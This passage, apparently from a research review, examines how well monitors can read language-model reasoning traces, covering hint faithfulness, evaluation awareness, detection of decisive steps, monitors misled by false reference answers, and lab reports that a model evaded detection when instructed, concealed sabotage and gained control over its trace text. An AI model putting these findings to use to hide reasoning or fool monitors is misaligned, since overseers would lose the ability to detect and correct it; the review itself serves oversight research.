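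The monitors flagged only about half of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error. These cases resemble misbehaviour that produces an acceptable result, because the answer doesn't reveal the problem. However, only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in side remarks, in attempts that the model dropped or repaired, or in numbers that didn't affect the result, so a monitor that missed one of them had overlooked a false statement but had not accepted a bad argument.

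### Backtracking, self-talk and confidence

A monitor can learn from backtracking what the model considered and rejected, and often where the model thinks it went wrong. Backtracking can also cause false alarms, because an abandoned idea looks like an intention to a monitor that doesn't read on. On the coding tasks, OpenAI found that the monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs because the traces contained improper shortcuts that the model had tried and then reversed, along with other suspicious-looking tricks. A monitor therefore has to follow an idea until the model acts on it or drops it.

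A monitor can use expressions of doubt to estimate how sure the model is. Models express doubt more often when a probe finds them less confident, and they make negative remarks more often about wrong steps. Both correlations are weak, and the absence of doubt is an even weaker sign, since most wrong answers come without a hedge. If a monitor can force early answers or read the model's activations, these probably measure confidence better than the model's remarks do.

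Some remarks are about the model's situation rather than the problem. Astra's traces showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor can take such a remark as a sign that the model might behave differently in real use. When OpenAI removed all tasks where either model had made one, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remarks don't seem to explain its better record. But a model can suspect a test without writing about it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitor's judgments about whether such thoughts led to an action are interpretations of the text, not measurements of cause.

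### Restatement and the reasons for an answer

Restatement shows how the model has understood the question. If the restatement drops a word, as in the marble problem, a monitor who compares it with the original question can catch the mistake before any calculation begins. Restatement is a poor guide to why the model chose its answer, because a monitor can easily mistake a repeated fact for a reason.

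Bürger and colleagues measured whether reasoning traces reveal what influenced a medical diagnosis. The models often listed every detail about the patient at the start and never used some of them again. A monitor that treated each mention as an influence would have counted every listed detail. The researchers had a language model separate details that were only repeated from those used in the reasoning, and they counted only those that were used. On a sample of 498 labels, this judge agreed with people about 93% to 95% of the time.

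The distinction affects how to interpret a large study of misleading hints. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer a hint suggested, and searched the text for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
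| Neither | 11.8% |

Such words appeared in the trace in 87.8% of cases and in the final answer in 32.8%, which is a strong argument for reading traces and not just answers. But the first figure probably overstates how often traces contain an acknowledgment of the hint's influence. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "expert", so a trace that only repeated the prompt would have counted. Traces are also much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain a given word. Any paraphrases the search missed would have lowered the figures.

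Even a sentence that correctly names the hint may be narration. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, with or without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint raised the model's agreement with the hinted verdict from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In an example they show, the model was headed for the hinted verdict from the start, and no later sentence changed the probability of that verdict, including those that mentioned the hint. Those mentions would still have helped a monitor determine why the model chose its answer.

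### Text after commitment

Text written after the model has settled on an answer can confirm what it chose and may restate the reasons, but a monitor can't assume those reasons led to the choice. This text can also contain corrections, so skipping it would be risky. The next table summarises what each kind of text offers a monitor. "Indirect" means that an experiment bears on the point without isolating that kind of text.

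| Kind of text | What it can tell a monitor | How it can mislead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What the model intends | It may describe an act mildly, or the model may drop the plan | Indirect, from tests of agents |
| Substantive inference | Whether the model made a mistake | A fluent derivation can hide an error, even from strong monitors | Fairly direct, but from written solutions |
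| Backtracking and checking | What the model rejected, and where it suspects an error | A rejected idea looks like an intention, and a check may repeat the error | Indirect |
| Self-talk | How sure the model is | Some remarks are habit, and many doubts go unwritten | Indirect, from correlations |
| Restatement | How the model understood the question | A repeated fact looks like a reason | Indirect |
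| Text after commitment | Which answer the model chose | A justification looks like the original reason | Inferred from studies of early commitment |

### Whether readers can find the steps that matter

A trace can run to hundreds of steps, so it would help if a monitor could pick out the ones that decide the answer. Du and colleagues tested this on traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, where 1.8% of steps were consequential. Four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters read the traces and rated each step's importance. The researchers also trained versions of these models as critics, using other traces with known results.

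They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential. The true labels are estimates, so no reader could score 1. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half of their continuations to predict the labels obtained from the other half, which gave about 0.5 to 0.6.

The best untrained judge did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, roughly half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with right answers. If a critic selected five steps out of 1,000 at the precision Du and colleagues measured, about three would be consequential when the answers were wrong, and fewer than one when they were right. Random selection would find about 0.1 consequential steps.

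Part of the advantage on wrong answers may arise because the consequential step in those traces is often the statement of the final answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the reasoning. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which steps were decisive. But even the larger critics were modest in size, and stronger models might find more.

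A more basic reason to expect low scores is that a step's advantage depends on what the model would probably have written instead, which the trace doesn't show. The two checks in the geometry trace looked alike, but only one changed the model's course. A reader who can't tell them apart may still see that a calculation is wrong or that a plan is harmful. The result is mainly a reason not to let a reader decide which parts of a trace are safe to ignore.

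Li and colleagues found another gap between reading a trace and measuring what happens inside the model. They asked three language models to classify mismatches between the trace and the model's internal commitment, using only the text. These judges largely agreed with one another (0.78 on a chance-corrected scale), but they labelled 82% of the inspected cases as premature convergence instead of confabulated steps. Premature convergence means the model settles on an answer at least two steps before stating it, while confabulated steps are text that continues after the model has settled.

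The result shows that readers can agree with one another without agreeing with the internal measurements. The 82% is not an error rate, though, because both labels imply that the model settled early, and in a larger sample, 68.4% of mismatched steps met the definition of more than one category. The detectors also have problems, discussed in an earlier section.

### The argument that necessary reasoning must show

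The necessity argument, made by Korbak and colleagues and by Emmons and colleagues in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary*, is a reason to think monitoring can work despite narration. If a harmful act takes more reasoning than a model can do without its trace, the incriminating steps have to appear in the text, and a monitor can read them if the model writes in ordinary language. A trace that is 90% repetition would still be monitorable if the other 10% contained the plan.

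The high coverage scores fit this argument because they come from tasks chosen to be hard enough to need a trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a finding that also fits. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to, but it showed no sign of hiding reasoning in unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

However, the number of such tasks is growing. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without a trace than earlier models could, including on tasks where it can't move the reasoning into its actions or final answer. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can handle this way, measured by how long the task takes people, may have grown about tenfold. The argument therefore covers fewer harmful acts than it did for earlier models.

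The diagnosis results of Bürger and colleagues, described in the first section, challenge the argument even where the model needs its trace. Their measure starts from the smallest share of responses that a factor must have influenced,

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with,

where p_with and p_without are the chances of the answer with and without that factor in the prompt. If a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, then R = 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%. The monitorability score is the share of traces that use the factor as a reason, divided by R, up to a maximum of 1. If only 1% of the traces did so, the score would be 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05. For the patient's sex and one other attribute, the scores were close to zero.

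The researchers tested one possible explanation, that the model did the difficult reasoning in the text and took the patient's sex into account only at the end. They took traces that the model had written without the attribute in the prompt and cut them where its answer had settled. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the trace fixed and forced an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other attribute, which suggests that the attributes acted mostly by changing what the model wrote, although the traces hardly ever gave them as reasons. However, the model had already settled on an answer, so the attribute may have been added too late to change it much.

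A diagnosis that shifts with the patient's sex is very different from a plan to do harm, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters. The argument may well hold for acts that need many steps of reasoning about the harmful goal itself, as Bürger and colleagues also suspect. It is weaker for bias, or for doing a task slightly worse than possible, because the harmful part may need hardly any reasoning of its own.

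The argument also depends on a monitor recognising the incriminating steps when it reads them. Yeadon and colleagues' results show that this can depend heavily on how the monitor judges the answer. When they gave monitors the correct answer, average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. The gain in detecting errors came from solutions with wrong answers, of which the monitors flagged 29.9 percentage points more. For solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the change was −8.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 24 cases. Comparing each final answer with the correct one, without reading any steps, would have given a balanced accuracy of 88.8%.

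They then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the monitors a false reference answer:

- When the reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged 65.9 points fewer faulty solutions than with the true reference, and 38.9 points fewer than with none. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error without a reference. With the false reference, it passed the solution in 55.4% of them.
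- When the reference contradicted a sound solution, the monitors flagged 58.0 points more of them. In 82.9% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution and not the conclusion.

The monitors changed their verdicts on steps they had already judged correctly, which goes beyond reasonably trusting a derivation more because its result is known to be right. Even Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best monitors without a reference, did this. A monitor could similarly be too lenient towards an unsound process that leads to a result it expects. However, these solutions contain honest mistakes, and a written plan to deceive may be much easier to recognise than a subtle error in physics.

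### What laboratories report about their own traces

The leading laboratories can read their models' raw traces and publish some summary results. OpenAI compared monitors given only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or all three. On average across its tests, monitors did better when the model wrote longer traces, and monitors with access to the trace did much better than those given only the actions and outputs.

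By this measure, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only the trace did worse with Astra at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and to more traces that are empty or nearly empty. Cutting text that a model doesn't need for its answer may therefore make the model harder to monitor, because the monitor may need some of that text.

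Length does not explain everything, because monitors still did worse on a test with health questions when the two models' traces were equally long. In this test, a patient's opinion in the prompt changed how often Astra gave each answer, but its trace gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so monitors that saw only the outputs did better. The usual pattern in Young's data is the opposite, with the trace mentioning what the answer omits.

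Monitors without access to the trace did better on Astra overall, but in one sabotage test they caught it more often because it was worse at concealing what it had done. OpenAI notes that it was no less inclined to try.

OpenAI also found that remarks about grading, rewards or monitoring became slightly more common during training, by an amount that varied between datasets. Astra's ability to control what it writes in its trace increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI has not found the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of traces to any significant degree.

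Other developers have reported similar concerns. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it found the traces legible and informative. Anthropic's reports score unfaithful reasoning, and the scores show that the problem persists but is improving in its more powerful models. Traces can also be hard to read in practice. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to extracts from their traces, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow the originals.

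Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read raw traces and check relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much reading the trace adds to watching the actions

Each of the five has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer covers them all. The tests differ too much to compare companies fairly, and outsiders can't repeat most of them without the traces. None of the five measures separates plans from restatements or self-talk. If a model stopped writing down its plans but kept repeating the question in clear prose, its readability score could stay the same. Only a test of what the monitor catches would probably reveal the loss.
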